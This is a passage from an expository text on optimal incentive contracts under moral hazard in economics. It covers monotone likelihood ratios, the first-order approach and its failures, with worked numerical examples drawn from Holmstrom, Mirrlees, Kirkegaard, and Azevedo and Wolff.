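Without assumptions about the probabilities, Grossman and Hart could prove very little about the shape of an optimal contract. According to Dean's summary, the agent's pay cannot fall at every step from the worst outcome to the best, and neither can the amount the principal keeps. There must also be some pair of outcomes for which the better one gives the agent more and the principal no less. With only two outcomes, the agent's pay must therefore be higher for the better one, but with more than two, these results allow pay to fall over part of the range.

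The simplest way to guarantee that pay rises with the result is to target the costliest action, because the principal then has no costlier action to deter. Under MLRP, every term in the payment formula then rises with the result. Dütting and colleagues prove that if the agent is also risk-neutral, a single payment for the best outcome is optimal.

For other actions, economists usually add the convexity condition (CDFC), which requires effort to have diminishing returns. Suppose one action's cost is a weighted average of the costs of two others. Under CDFC, its probability of producing any given result or worse must be no higher than the same weighted average of the other two actions' probabilities.

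Dean's proof for a risk-averse agent first removes every action costlier than the intended one. Under MLRP, the cheapest contract for the remaining problem has pay that rises with results, and it leaves the agent indifferent between the intended action and some less costly one. The proof then restores the costlier actions. Because pay rises with results, CDFC implies that the agent's payoff from the intended action is at least a weighted average of his payoffs from the less costly action and any costlier one. Since he is indifferent between the first two, no costlier action can be better for him, and the contract still induces the intended action.

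The six-outcome example violates CDFC badly. If the agent took action 2 one time in six and action 4 the rest of the time, his average cost would be 2, the same as for action 3. His result would be 5 or less about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent under action 3. The last 0.2 units of effort shift the results as far as each earlier full unit.

The spanning condition is stricter about the probabilities but easier to picture. There are two basic ways of working that satisfy MLRP, and every action is a mixture of them. If action $i$ puts weight $e_i$ on the better one, whose probabilities are $p^H_j$, then

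$$1-\frac{F_{kj}}{F_{ij}}=(e_i-e_k)\,\frac{p^H_j-p^L_j}{F_{ij}} .$$

Every alternative now contributes the same pattern across outcomes, multiplied by a positive or negative number. Pay must therefore rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat. Falling pay would lead the agent to choose the mixture that takes the least effort, so a contract that induces any effort must make pay rise with results.

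If the agent is risk-neutral, a condition on welfare can replace these restrictions on the shape of the probabilities. Dütting and colleagues show that if MLRP holds and costlier actions always produce more welfare, some optimal contract pays only for the best outcome. Their proof gradually moves payment from lower outcomes to the best one, keeping the agent's average pay for the intended action constant. This makes less costly actions less attractive to him and costlier ones more attractive. If a costlier action becomes equally attractive, the principal would prefer it, because the agent is no better off and she gets the extra welfare. The original action could not have been optimal in that case.

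This condition nearly holds in the six-outcome example. Welfare rises over the first three actions and falls by only 0.1 at the fourth. If action 4 cost the agent 2.05 instead of 2.2, welfare would rise with every action. The principal would then replace the strange schedule with one that pays 8.2 for a result of 5.2 and nothing for any other.

Ke and Ryan change the outcomes instead. They assume that results can fall anywhere in an interval, as revenue roughly can, and prove that MLRP then guarantees a monotone optimal contract under some further technical conditions. These conditions do not require CDFC or anything else that would reduce the agent's choice to small changes of effort. The key step in their proof shows that only one alternative action, $\hat a$, matters. With a risk-neutral principal, the payment formula becomes

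$$\frac{1}{u'(t(x))}=\lambda+\delta\left(1-\frac{f(x,\hat a)}{f(x,a)}\right),$$

where $f(x,a)$ is the probability density of result $x$ under the intended action $a$, and $\delta$ is the multiplier on the constraint against $\hat a$. This has the same form as the two-action formula, so pay rises under MLRP if $\hat a$ is a lower level of effort. Ke and Ryan attribute falling pay in the finite case to a lack of flexibility, since the principal has only a few payments to adjust. They consider an interval of outcomes a milder assumption in many settings than the conditions it replaces. It is less natural for a salesperson who sells three or four machines a year.

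In some papers, pay rises with results by assumption. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, show that debt contracts are optimal under a condition weaker than MLRP, but they assume that neither party's payoff can fall as results improve.

### Agents who can reshape the results

In the models so far, the agent chooses among a few actions or picks a single level of effort, while the principal can adjust every payment separately. Holmstrom suspects that this imbalance produces the complicated contracts, because an agent with more options can force the principal to offer a simpler one.

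Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, take this idea to its limit by letting the agent choose any probability distribution over results. They assume his cost varies smoothly with the distribution and never falls when he shifts probability towards better results. Pay must then rise over all the results he produces. If a low result paid more than a higher one, he could increase his pay without increasing his cost by moving probability from the higher result to the lower one.

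With two results, 0 and 1, the agent chooses the probability $p$ of a 1 at a cost $c(p)$. To induce a probability $p^*$ strictly between zero and one, the principal must satisfy

$$u(t(1))-u(t(0))=c'(p^*) .$$

The extra utility from the better result equals the marginal cost of making it more likely. Georgiadis and colleagues prove that the same rule holds at every result, for any number of possible results. The principal can then choose only the overall level of pay, which limited liability determines. If the agent is risk-neutral and his cost depends only on the average result, he earns a commission on everything above the worst result, at a rate equal to the marginal cost of raising the average.

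The principal pays the agent for the marginal cost of each result, and likelihood ratios have no role in setting these payments. They would matter if the agent chose from a fixed menu of actions, because deviating would then leave a recognisable pattern in the results that the principal could punish. Here the agent can make any result slightly more or less likely, so he has no characteristic way of deviating.

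The assumption about costs is reasonable whenever the agent can secretly discard output, since he can then turn a good result into a worse one without extra effort. The salesperson in the six-outcome example has only four actions and, in the model, cannot cancel an order afterwards, which is part of the reason falling pay is optimal there. Most real agents have somewhat more freedom than this salesperson and much less than the agent in the flexible model.

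### Paying for initiative

Falling pay can also be optimal when the principal wants to encourage initiative. Chade and Swinkels (2025), in *Initiative*, study a principal who wants the agent to choose a risky project over a safe one and then work hard on it. An academic, for instance, can choose a topic that will almost certainly lead to publishable papers or one that will probably fail but might matter a great deal. The university sees only the output. Failure suggests that the academic worked less hard, but it also suggests that they chose the risky topic, since a safe one would rarely have failed, whereas a modest success suggests that they played safe.

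A small discrete version of their model shows how this affects pay. The agent's utility from a payment $t$ is $\sqrt t$, working lowers his utility by 1, and he could earn a guaranteed 81 elsewhere. The safe project takes no effort.

| Result | Risky project, working | Risky project, coasting | Safe project | Optimal pay without the safe project | Optimal pay with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | 60% | 30% | 44 | 64 |
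| Modest success | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100 | 36 |
| Breakthrough | 25% | 15% | 20% | 278 | 324 |

If the risky project were the only one available, the principal would pay 44 for failure, 100 for a modest success and 278 for a breakthrough. Under that schedule, an agent who could choose the safe project would do so, because a modest success pays well and is easy to get. To make him take the risk, she raises his pay for failure and for a breakthrough and cuts it sharply for a modest success, which now pays less than failure. Her average payment rises from about 117 to 122. MLRP holds between working and coasting on the risky project, but it fails when the safe project is included, because failure and a breakthrough are both less likely on the safe project than with hard work on the risky one.

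In the full model, where effort and output are continuous, Chade and Swinkels find that the principal typically treats failure more gently and mediocrity more harshly than she would if effort were her only concern. They suggest this may explain why executives' stock options and academic tenure reward success steeply but punish failure only lightly. The pattern may not hold when encouraging initiative also changes the incentive to work. For example, if it weakens that incentive, the principal may have to punish very low output more harshly to restore it.

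Pay falls as output rises only if the safe project is attractive enough. Chade and Swinkels also assume that the agent cannot destroy output. In the small example, an agent with a modest success would gain 28 by passing it off as a failure.

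## Solving for continuous effort with the first-order approach

A real salesperson can make one more phone call or stay ten minutes longer, so his effort can take any value in a range rather than one of four levels. To make him choose a particular level, the principal has to satisfy infinitely many incentive constraints, one for each other level. She could consider only a hundred levels and solve the problem by computer, but she would get a table of payments with no formula to explain them.

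Economists usually take a shortcut called the first-order approach. If a level of effort is the agent's best choice, working slightly more or slightly less cannot make him better off, so the slope of his expected utility must be zero at that level. The principal imposes this one equation in place of all the incentive constraints. The slope can also be zero at a local minimum, as Kirkegaard (2017) points out in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, so the principal still has to check afterwards that this effort is the agent's best choice.

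The approach dates from the early 1970s. Its first users treated output as a function of effort and luck, and had to assume that the payment schedule was smooth, without jumps. James Mirrlees instead treated effort as a choice among probability distributions of output, so that only the distributions had to be smooth. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, adopted this version and derived the payment formula that economists still use. He had to assume that the agent's best choice under the optimal contract was unique, and admitted in a footnote that "regrettably we have to leave the question about its validity open". Mirrlees had already shown that the approach can give the wrong answer in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, which circulated from 1975 and was published as Mirrlees (1999).

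### Deriving the payment formula

Let $y$ be the output, $w(y)$ the payment for it and $f(y\mid a)$ the probability density of output when the agent's effort is $a$. Effort costs him $c(a)$ in utility. His expected utility is

$$U(a)=\int u(w(y))\,f(y\mid a)\,dy-c(a).$$

The principal wants him to choose effort $a^*$. Setting the slope of $U$ to zero there gives

$$\int u(w(y))\,f_a(y\mid a^*)\,dy=c'(a^*),$$

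where $f_a$ is the rate at which the density changes as effort rises. The left side is what a little more effort earns him, and the right side is what it costs him.

The score is the proportional version of that change, $s(y)=f_a(y\mid a^*)/f(y\mid a^*)$. A score of 0.01 means that one more unit of effort makes the output about one per cent more likely. Since $f_a=s f$, the principal's problem is to minimise her expected payment subject to two constraints, participation and the zero slope. With $\bar U$ as the agent's reservation utility, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as the multipliers, the Lagrangian is

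$$\int w f\,dy+\lambda\Big[\bar U+c(a^*)-\int u(w)f\,dy\Big]+\mu\Big[c'(a^*)-\int u(w)\,s f\,dy\Big].$$

Apart from constants, this equals

$$\int \big[\,w(y)-(\lambda+\mu s(y))\,u(w(y))\,\big]\,f(y\mid a^*)\,dy .$$

The payment for each output appears only in the term for that output, so the principal can choose each payment separately. Setting the derivative of the bracket with respect to $w(y)$ to zero gives $1=(\lambda+\mu s(y))\,u'(w(y))$, or

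$$\frac{1}{u'(w(y))}=\lambda+\mu\,s(y).$$

If limited liability applies and this equation would require a payment below zero, the principal pays zero.

The formula is the two-action formula from the previous section, with the alternative effort level very close to $a^*$. If the agent could only choose between $a^*$ and a slightly lower effort $a^*-h$, the term $1-f(y\mid a^*-h)/f(y\mid a^*)$ would be approximately $h\,s(y)$.

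### What the multipliers do

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the general level of pay and rises with the agent's reservation utility, while $\mu$ sets how strongly pay responds to evidence of effort.

In any contract that follows the formula, $\mu$ must be positive. Total probability is always one, so if extra effort makes some outputs more likely, it must make others less likely, and the average score is zero. The zero-slope condition therefore requires the covariance between the agent's utility from pay and the score to equal $c'(a^*)$, which is positive. If $\mu$ were zero or negative, pay would be flat or would fall as the score rose, and the covariance could not be positive.

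Pay therefore always rises with the score, and it rises with output if the score does. For continuous effort, MLRP means that the score never falls as output rises. In the six-outcome example, pay fell even though MLRP held, because the principal had to deter an action that took more effort than the one she wanted. The first-order approach leaves out such distant alternatives, so the pay it prescribes can fall only where the score falls.

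Holmstrom interprets the formula as a trade-off between incentives and risk. Moving pay away from a flat wage at a given output gives the agent more incentive the larger $f_a$ is, but exposes the agent to more risk the larger $f$ is. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, concludes that the largest payments go to outputs that are informative but rare.

Holmstrom's 1979 paper includes a case that can be solved by hand. A repairman services a machine, and his effort $a$ is the average time until it breaks down again. The time $y$ has an exponential distribution, and the principal earns 1 per unit of time. The repairman's utility from pay is $2\sqrt w$, and his effort costs him $a^2$. The score is $(y-a)/a^2$, and $1/u'(w)=\sqrt w$, so the formula becomes

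$$\sqrt{w(y)}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{y-a}{a^2}.$$

For an effort of 1/2, the score is $4y-2$, with a variance of 4. The zero-slope condition is then $2\mu\times 4=2a=1$, so $\mu=1/8$. If his reservation utility is 3/4, the participation constraint gives $\lambda=1/2$. The payment is

$$w(y)=\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac12 y\right)^2 .$$

The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine fails immediately, 1/4 if it lasts the average time and 1 if it lasts three times the average. Each extra hour earns him more than the one before, which is surprising for an agent who dislikes risk. Holmstrom explains that early breakdowns are common, so penalizing them heavily would expose the repairman to a lot of risk, whereas long runs are rare and the principal can reward them generously.

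The shortcut is safe here because the repairman's expected utility under these payments, $\tfrac12+a-a^2$, has a single peak at $a=1/2$. The principal would still like him to work harder, because a little more effort would raise her expected revenue by 1 per unit and her expected payment by only 3/4. Holmstrom proves that, in general, the principal would like more effort from the agent when she has chosen both the effort and the contract optimally, provided that effort shifts output upwards.

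### Normal output and log utility

In *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, Azevedo and Wolff (2025) use a case with more realistic numbers, with output and money in thousands of dollars. Output is normally distributed with a mean equal to the agent's effort $a$ and a standard deviation of 50. The agent starts with wealth of 50, his utility is the logarithm of his total wealth, and his disutility from effort is $a^2/30000$. The payment cannot be negative.

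Suppose the principal wants an effort of 100. This costs the agent 1/3 in utility, which means he would give up about 28 per cent of his wealth to avoid it. The score of a normal distribution is the distance from the mean divided by the variance, here $(y-100)/2500$. With log utility, $1/u'$ is simply total wealth, $50+w$. The formula is therefore

$$w(y)=\max\left\{0,\;\lambda-50+\mu\,\frac{y-100}{2500}\right\}.$$

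In this case $\lambda$ is the agent's total wealth when output is exactly 100, and $\mu/2500$ is his share of each further dollar.

The two constraints determine the two multipliers, but the principal has to solve for them numerically because of the zero floor. If the agent's alternative is a job that pays 9 and takes no effort, the solution is $\lambda\approx 84.4$ and $\mu\approx 1{,}719$. The agent gets nothing for the first 50 of output and about 69 cents of every dollar above that.

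| Output | Pay | Chance of a lower output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 16% |
| 100 | 34 | 50% |
| 150 | 69 | 84% |
| 200 | 103 | 98% |

The zero-slope condition requires the agent's average utility gain from one more unit of effort to equal its marginal cost. That extra unit raises output by one unit whatever his luck. If output is above 50, his pay rises by 0.69, which adds $0.69/(50+w)$ to his utility, and if output is below 50, he gains nothing. The average gain is 1/150, which equals the marginal cost at an effort of 100. The agent's expected utility peaks at that level under these payments, so the first-order approach gives the right answer here.

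The principal pays about 37.2 on average. If she could observe the agent's effort, a flat wage of 32.3 would be enough, so hidden effort costs her about 5.

This schedule is shaped like a call option, which pays nothing until a price passes a set level, the strike price, and then pays a dollar for each dollar above it. The agent in effect holds options on 69 per cent of the output with a strike price of 50. Azevedo and Wolff show that the strike price falls as his reservation utility rises. If his alternative paid 42 instead of 9, the principal would start paying him at an output of zero, and his share would rise to about 85 per cent. An extra dollar adds less to his utility when he is richer, so she has to offer larger differences in pay to get the same effort.

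Without the floor on payments, this case would have no optimal contract, because the right side of the formula would be negative at very low outputs.

### How the assumptions set the shape

The schedule is a straight line above the strike price because log utility makes the agent's wealth linear in the score, and the normal distribution makes the score linear in output. Changing either assumption usually makes the schedule curve.

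The table below uses standard utility functions. Constant relative risk aversion means the agent would pay the same fraction of his wealth to avoid a gamble over a given fraction of it, however rich he is. Its coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much he dislikes risk, and log utility is the case $\gamma=1$. Constant absolute risk aversion means he would pay the same number of dollars to avoid a given gamble, however rich he is.

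| Utility | Distribution of output | Wealth where pay is positive | Shape of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Normal | $\lambda+\mu s$ | straight line |
| Log | Lognormal | $\lambda+\mu s$, with $s$ linear in $\log y$ | flattens |
| Constant relative, $\gamma=1/2$ | Normal | $(\lambda+\mu s)^2$ | steepens |
| Constant relative, $\gamma=2$ | Normal | $\sqrt{\lambda+\mu s}$ | flattens |
| Constant absolute, coefficient $\alpha$ | Normal | $\log(\lambda+\mu s)/\alpha$ | flattens |

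The repairman's schedule steepens because his utility has $\gamma=1/2$. At $\gamma=2$, the cost of providing another unit of utility rises so quickly as the agent gets richer that large bonuses are poor value.

Azevedo and Wolff point out that many other common distributions have scores that are linear in output, including the exponential, Poisson, binomial, geometric and gamma. With log utility, pay under all of them is a straight line in output above a strike price. Output cannot be negative under these distributions, so the score has a lowest value. If the agent's pay is still positive at that value, the kink disappears and the whole schedule is a straight line. Azevedo and Wolff note that Marcus Opp derived the same result independently, and that accounting researchers had earlier obtained versions of it by assuming that the first-order approach was valid.

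A linear contract of this kind resembles a commission, but it is optimal only for a particular utility function and a distribution from a particular family, so it offers little support for commissions in general. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) doubts that the model can explain why so many firms pay piece rates. The jobs differ too much for their likelihood ratios all to be alike.

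### Scores that rise and then fall

Wherever the score falls as output rises, pay falls too. Holmström's example is a distribution with two humps, one for bad times and one for good times. Suppose hard work centres the humps on 50 and 150, each with a standard deviation of 15, and slacking moves both down by 5. More effort always shifts output upwards. Yet an output of 70 is about 1.6 times as likely if the agent worked hard, while an output of 130 is about 1.5 times as likely if he slacked. This is because 70 looks like a good performance in bad times, and 130 looks like a poor performance in good times. The optimal schedule therefore pays more for 70 than for 130. With only two levels of effort the formula is exact, so this result does not depend on the first-order approach.

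A single hump can produce the same problem if extreme results are common enough. Azevedo and Wolff include the Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has fatter tails. With a centre of 100, a scale of 20 and 1.15 degrees of freedom (the fewer, the fatter the tails), its score is

$$s(y)=\frac{2.15\,(y-100)}{460+(y-100)^2}.$$

The score rises until output reaches about 121, then falls back towards zero. An output of 200 has the same score as an output of 104.6, so the formula pays the same for both. Because the distribution's tails are so fat, a very high output is mostly luck and is weak evidence of effort. The score is lowest at an output of about 79, so the formula would pay the agent at least as much for a far worse result. Azevedo and Wolff found that the first-order approach often fails for this distribution, so the true optimum can differ from these payments.

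Even tails slightly fatter than normal can make optimal pay fall at high outputs. A Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and a scale of 50 looks much like the normal distribution in the worked case, but its score starts to fall once output passes about 258, which happens only about once in 200 tries. A principal with a few dozen past results could not tell the two distributions apart, so she would not know whether pay should keep rising at the top.

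## Checking the first-order answer and repairing it when it fails

The first-order approach ensures only that the agent cannot gain from small changes in effort, so the agent may still prefer a very different effort level under the schedule it produces. Mirrlees used a small example to show how badly the approach can fail, and researchers still test new methods on that example.

### Mirrlees's counterexample

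In this example, the principal chooses a payment $x$ and the agent chooses an action $z$, which can be any number. Her payoff is $-(x-2)^2-(z-1)^2$, so she would most like to pay 2 and get an action of 1. The agent maximises

$$U(x,z)=x\,e^{-(z+1)^2}+e^{-(z-1)^2}.$$

When the payment $x$ is close to 1, this utility has humps near $z=-1$ and $z=1$, and a larger payment mainly raises the one near $-1$. Kirkegaard (2012), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, suggests reading $x$ as a bonus, $e^{-(z+1)^2}$ as roughly the chance of earning it, and $-e^{-(z-1)^2}$ as the cost of the action. The bonus therefore rewards an action near $z=-1$, which the principal does not want.

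Setting the slope of the agent's utility to zero gives

$$x=\frac{1-z}{1+z}\,e^{4z}.$$

The principal's best point on this curve is $x\approx1.99$ and $z\approx0.895$, where she expects a payoff of about $-0.01$. The agent's utility there is about 1.04, and no small change of action would raise it. But he can get about 2.01 by choosing $z\approx-0.98$, so he does, and the principal gets $-3.92$.

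The true optimum comes from comparing each positive action with its mirror image:

$$U(x,-z)-U(x,z)=(x-1)\left[e^{-(z-1)^2}-e^{-(z+1)^2}\right].$$

The bracket is positive for any positive $z$, so the agent never chooses a positive action if the payment exceeds 1. At a payment of exactly 1, the two humps are equally high, and he is indifferent between $z\approx0.957$ and $z\approx-0.957$. The principal's best option is to pay 1 and rely on the usual tie-breaking convention, which gives her a payoff of $-1.002$. Paying less would bring the action slightly closer to 1, but the lower payment would reduce her payoff by far more than the change in action would raise it. If she paid 1.01, the agent would jump to the negative action and her payoff would fall to about $-4.8$.

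The binding constraint is the one against $z\approx-0.957$, which is far from the intended action, and the zero-slope equation leaves it out. Adding that single constraint to the shortcut problem gives the principal the right answer. Without it, she cannot find the answer even by comparing every solution to the shortcut's optimality conditions. As Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, the true optimum is not among those solutions. At the true optimum, she would still appear to gain by paying more if she considered only the shortcut problem.

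### The same failure with two outcomes

Kirkegaard also gives an example that looks more like a job. The agent can choose any effort $a$ from 0 to 2/3, which costs him $a$ in utility. The result is worth 9.4 with probability

$$p(a)=a+\tfrac12(a^2-a^3)$$

and 5 otherwise. The agent's utility from a payment is its square root, and his reservation utility is 2, which a flat wage of 4 would provide. Effort has increasing returns up to $a=1/3$ and diminishing returns after that.

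| Contract | Pay for 5 | Pay for 9.4 | Agent's effort | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, as calculated | 4.03 | 8.31 | 0.464 | 1.033 |
| Shortcut, in practice | 4.03 | 8.31 | 0 | 0.973 |
| Flat wage | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| True optimum | 4 | 8.35 | 0.5 | 1.031 |

The shortcut contract gives the agent a utility of 2 if he makes the intended effort. If he does nothing, he gets 4.03 for certain, a utility of 2.007. He therefore does nothing, and the principal would have done better with a flat wage. The true optimum changes each payment by only a few hundredths, but it makes the agent willing to work.

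To induce an effort $a^*$ between the two extremes, the principal must make the two payments differ in utility by $1/p'(a^*)$. The agent then prefers $a^*$ to doing nothing only if $p(a^*)/p'(a^*)\ge a^*$. With this $p$, that means $a^*\ge 1/2$, so no payments can induce an effort between 0 and 1/2. This matches Hermalin and Katz's result for a finite list of actions, because the agent could get the same odds with less effort on average by randomising between no effort and an effort of 1/2.

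### Conditions that make the shortcut safe

Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, proved that the shortcut is valid if the likelihood ratio is monotone (MLRP) and the distribution function is convex in effort (CDFC). MLRP makes pay rise with output. A rising schedule is in effect a stack of small bonuses, one for passing each level of output, and CDFC means that effort has diminishing returns in the chance of passing any of these levels. Integrating the agent's expected utility by parts shows the same thing:

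$$U(a)=u(w(\bar y))-\int F(y\mid a)\,du(w(y))-c(a),$$

where $\bar y$ is the highest possible output and $F(y\mid a)$ is the probability of producing $y$ or less. If pay rises with output, $F$ is convex in effort and the cost $c$ is convex too, then $U$ is concave. A point with zero slope must then be the agent's best choice.

This argument works for any rising schedule, whatever its curvature, but it requires the distribution to satisfy CDFC, which is a strong condition. Suppose output is normal with a standard deviation of 50, and the agent gets a bonus if output passes 150. Raising effort from 50 to 100 increases his chance of the bonus from 2 to 16 per cent, and raising it from 100 to 150 increases the chance to 50 per cent. The returns to effort are increasing, so CDFC fails. It fails whenever output equals effort plus bell-shaped noise.

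Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, objected that very few textbook distributions satisfy CDFC. Conlon (2009), in *Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach to Multi-Signal Principal-Agent Problems*, adds that CDFC must fail when output is a very accurate signal of effort. The chance of missing a target then drops sharply from near one to near zero as effort passes the target, so it is not convex in effort.

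Jewitt replaced CDFC with a weaker requirement on the distribution and a stronger one on pay. Only the integral of the distribution function, $\int^y F(t\mid a)\,dt$, has to be convex in effort, but the agent's utility from pay must be both increasing and concave in output. If output is effort plus noise, the distribution always meets its requirement. The agent's utility from pay is then concave in effort for any given noise, so its average over the noise is also concave in effort.

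Kirkegaard explains the trade-off by comparing it with choices between gambles. We need first-order stochastic dominance to be sure that everyone who likes money prefers one gamble to another. Second-order dominance, which is weaker, is enough if we only need agreement among people who also dislike risk. Rogerson's condition corresponds to first-order dominance and Jewitt's to second-order dominance.

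The agent's utility from pay is concave in output if the score rises with output at a constant or diminishing rate and the agent's utility is a concave function of the right-hand side of the payment formula. Log utility and constant absolute risk aversion satisfy the second condition, as does constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient of at least 1/2. The repairman in the previous section has a coefficient of exactly 1/2, so his pay can rise at an increasing rate with output while his utility from it rises linearly.

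### More than one measure of performance

Most principals observe more than one signal, and neither set of conditions extends easily to that case. Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné generalised CDFC to several signals in 1994, and Conlon relaxed his version. Conlon's condition covers every set of results that a result cannot leave when one of its signals improves. Effort must have diminishing returns in raising the chance of landing in each such set. But adding signals can make the first-order approach harder to justify. Kirkegaard notes that Conlon's condition must fail when there are enough independent signals of the same kind, even if each satisfies Rogerson's condition on its own.

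Kirkegaard avoids this problem by looking only at the probability that all signals fall below given levels. With independent signals, this is the product of the separate probabilities. If each of them is decreasing and convex in effort, so is their product. This approach also requires one further restriction on the utility function for each extra signal, but the utility functions that meet Jewitt's requirement above meet them too.

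In 2015, Jin Yong Jung and Son Ku Kim instead imposed versions of the CDFC and Jewitt conditions on the distribution of the score, a single number that combines all the signals. They used the score because a risk-neutral principal's contract depends on the signals only through it.

### Why a floor on pay causes trouble

A floor on payments makes the agent's pay flat over low outputs and rising after that, so his utility from pay cannot be concave in output where pay starts to rise. Whenever the floor binds, Jewitt's conditions therefore fail, and the part of Jung and Kim's work that builds on them does not apply. Removing the floor does not make Jewitt's theorem usable when output is normally distributed and utility is logarithmic. Azevedo and Wolff point out that his other conditions hold in that case, but without a floor no optimal contract exists.

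Jung, Kim and Lee (2023), in *A Proxy-Contract Based Approach to the First-Order Approach in Agency Models*, avoid the problem by not requiring concavity. They construct a second contract, the proxy, under which the intended effort is known to be the agent's best choice. They compare the agent's utility from pay under the two contracts, as a function of the score. If the two curves cross twice in the right way, the real contract gives the agent the same expected utility as the proxy at the intended effort and less at every other effort. The intended effort is then his best choice under the real contract too, even if his expected utility has other local peaks. This argument covers normally distributed output with a binding floor, under some further conditions.

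### Tough contracts and the temptation to give up

The same normal case, with money in thousands of dollars, shows what can go wrong with a floor. When the agent's alternative was worth 9, the principal could induce an effort of 100 with a schedule whose payments started at an output of 50.

Now suppose his alternative is worth −1, so that refusing the contract is as bad for him as losing $1,000. The shortcut then gives a much tougher contract, which pays nothing for output up to about 93 and almost a full dollar for each dollar above that. Even with an effort of 100, the agent has a 44 per cent chance of getting nothing. He can do better by cutting his effort to about 12. He will then probably earn nothing, but he saves almost all the cost of working and still has a small chance of a large payment. This is worth about $1,600 more to him than making the intended effort.

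When the agent's outside option improves, the principal must pay him more at the intended effort, which she does partly by starting payment at a lower output. The lower threshold helps him much more if he works than if he gives up. With effort fixed at 100, the first-order approach becomes valid once his outside option is worth a little over $1,000. Azevedo and Wolff also let the principal choose the effort, and find that the approach fails at a reservation wage of −$1,000 but works at every positive one they illustrate, up to $50,000.

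In the September 2026 version of their paper, they prove a general theorem along these lines. For a fixed intended effort, the shortcut is valid at every sufficiently high reservation utility that the principal can still provide. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The agent must be at least moderately risk-averse. Log utility qualifies, and so do constant absolute risk aversion and constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient above 1, with some further conditions on the agent's wealth and on costs. An extension covers lower coefficients if the distribution meets stronger conditions.
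- The density of very bad outputs must be convex in effort, $f_{aa}(y\mid a)\ge 0$, over a large enough range of low scores. The agent can then always make such outputs less likely by working harder, but each further unit of effort does less.

The proof examines the curvature of the agent's utility. Since the density always integrates to one, the terms $f_{aa}$ integrate to zero, and so

$$U''(a)=\int\big[u(w(y))-u_0\big]\,f_{aa}(y\mid a)\,dy-c''(a),$$

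where $u_0$ is his utility from pay at an output with a score of zero. The bracket is negative at low scores, so if $f_{aa}\ge0$ there, that part of the integral makes his utility more concave.

As reservation utility rises, the point where pay begins must move into this safe region. If the principal kept paying nothing over a wider range, the growing gap between the agent's usual pay and zero would give him more incentive than the intended effort requires. Once pay begins in the safe region, the rest of the integral becomes too small to outweigh the curvature of the cost of effort, so the agent's utility is concave and has no second peak.

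For normal output, $f_{aa}$ is positive at any output more than one standard deviation below effort. In the worked case, effort can be as low as zero, so the safe region is output below −50. The shortcut already works when pay begins at an output of 50, so the theorem's condition is much stricter than this case requires.

Azevedo and Wolff tested the shortcut on 25 specifications with eight types of distribution. Except in the Student-t cases, the shortcut was valid at every reservation wage above a threshold that was at most slightly higher than the monopsony wage. The monopsony wage is what the job would be worth to the agent if the principal could ignore his alternatives.

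The fat-tailed Student-t distribution fails because it has no safe region. In the previous section's example, the score is lowest at an output near 79, and at an output of 0 it is only about 40 per cent as far below zero. The penalty under the formula is therefore harsher for a slight shortfall than for a disaster, and an agent who makes no effort escapes the worst of it. Azevedo and Wolff also report simple cases of failure with risk-neutral agents, even when the distribution meets their conditions.

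These results are consistent with the pessimism of earlier work, which looked for conditions that make the shortcut valid at every reservation utility. Any such condition must exclude even the normal case with log utility, because the shortcut fails there when the agent's reservation utility is low enough. The theorem also holds the intended effort fixed. If the principal chooses the effort too, a very high reservation utility usually pushes her towards the lowest effort, because rewarding work becomes so expensive.

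### Finding and adding the missing constraint

The simplest check is to plot the agent's utility under the proposed schedule at every level of effort. This requires no theorem about distributions, and it would have exposed each of the failures above. If utility is highest at the intended effort, the schedule is optimal for that effort, because it is the cheapest one that satisfies a weaker set of constraints.

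If the agent would do better with another effort, the principal can add a constraint against that effort and solve again. Mirrlees proposed these "no-jump" constraints in the 1970s. But the agent may then prefer yet another effort under the new schedule, and Ke and Ryan (2018) note in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems* that nobody had a general way to tell in advance which constraints would be needed.

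Azevedo and Wolff automate the search with an algorithm that starts from the shortcut contract and looks for the agent's most profitable deviation. If he would gain more than a small tolerance, the algorithm adds a constraint against that effort, solves for the multipliers again and repeats the search. A typical run takes between 3 and 14 milliseconds. An economist who solved a similar normal case in 2004 needed 51 minutes, though on older hardware.

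The algorithm is not guaranteed to stop, so a slower method serves as a backup. It divides outputs and efforts into grids and solves for the agent's utility at each output, as Grossman and Hart did for finite lists. This takes about a quarter of a second and finds the true optimum for the grid, but its payments for very rare outputs are erratic. Changing those payments hardly affects the average cost, so the solver does not determine them precisely. Strange jumps in the tails of a computed schedule are therefore unreliable unless a second method confirms them.

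Ke and Ryan find the right constraint without trial and error. For an intended effort $a$, an alternative $\hat a$ and a minimum utility $b$ for the agent, they work out the principal's best contract subject to only two constraints. The agent must get at least $b$, and he must not gain by switching to $\hat a$. They then find the alternative that minimises the principal's payoff from this contract, and finally the intended effort that maximises this minimum. They call the method a sandwich relaxation because a minimisation sits between two maximisations. If the worst alternative lies arbitrarily close to the intended effort, the method reduces to the zero-slope condition, so it also covers the cases where the shortcut is valid.

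Under MLRP and some technical assumptions, the sandwich relaxation gives the exact optimum if $b$ equals the agent's utility at that optimum. If the agent gets only his reservation utility at the optimum, $b$ is that reservation utility. Otherwise, the principal has to search for the right $b$. In one of Ke and Ryan's examples, the agent's reservation utility is −2 but he gets 0 at the optimum. The method works with $b=0$ and fails with $b=-2$.

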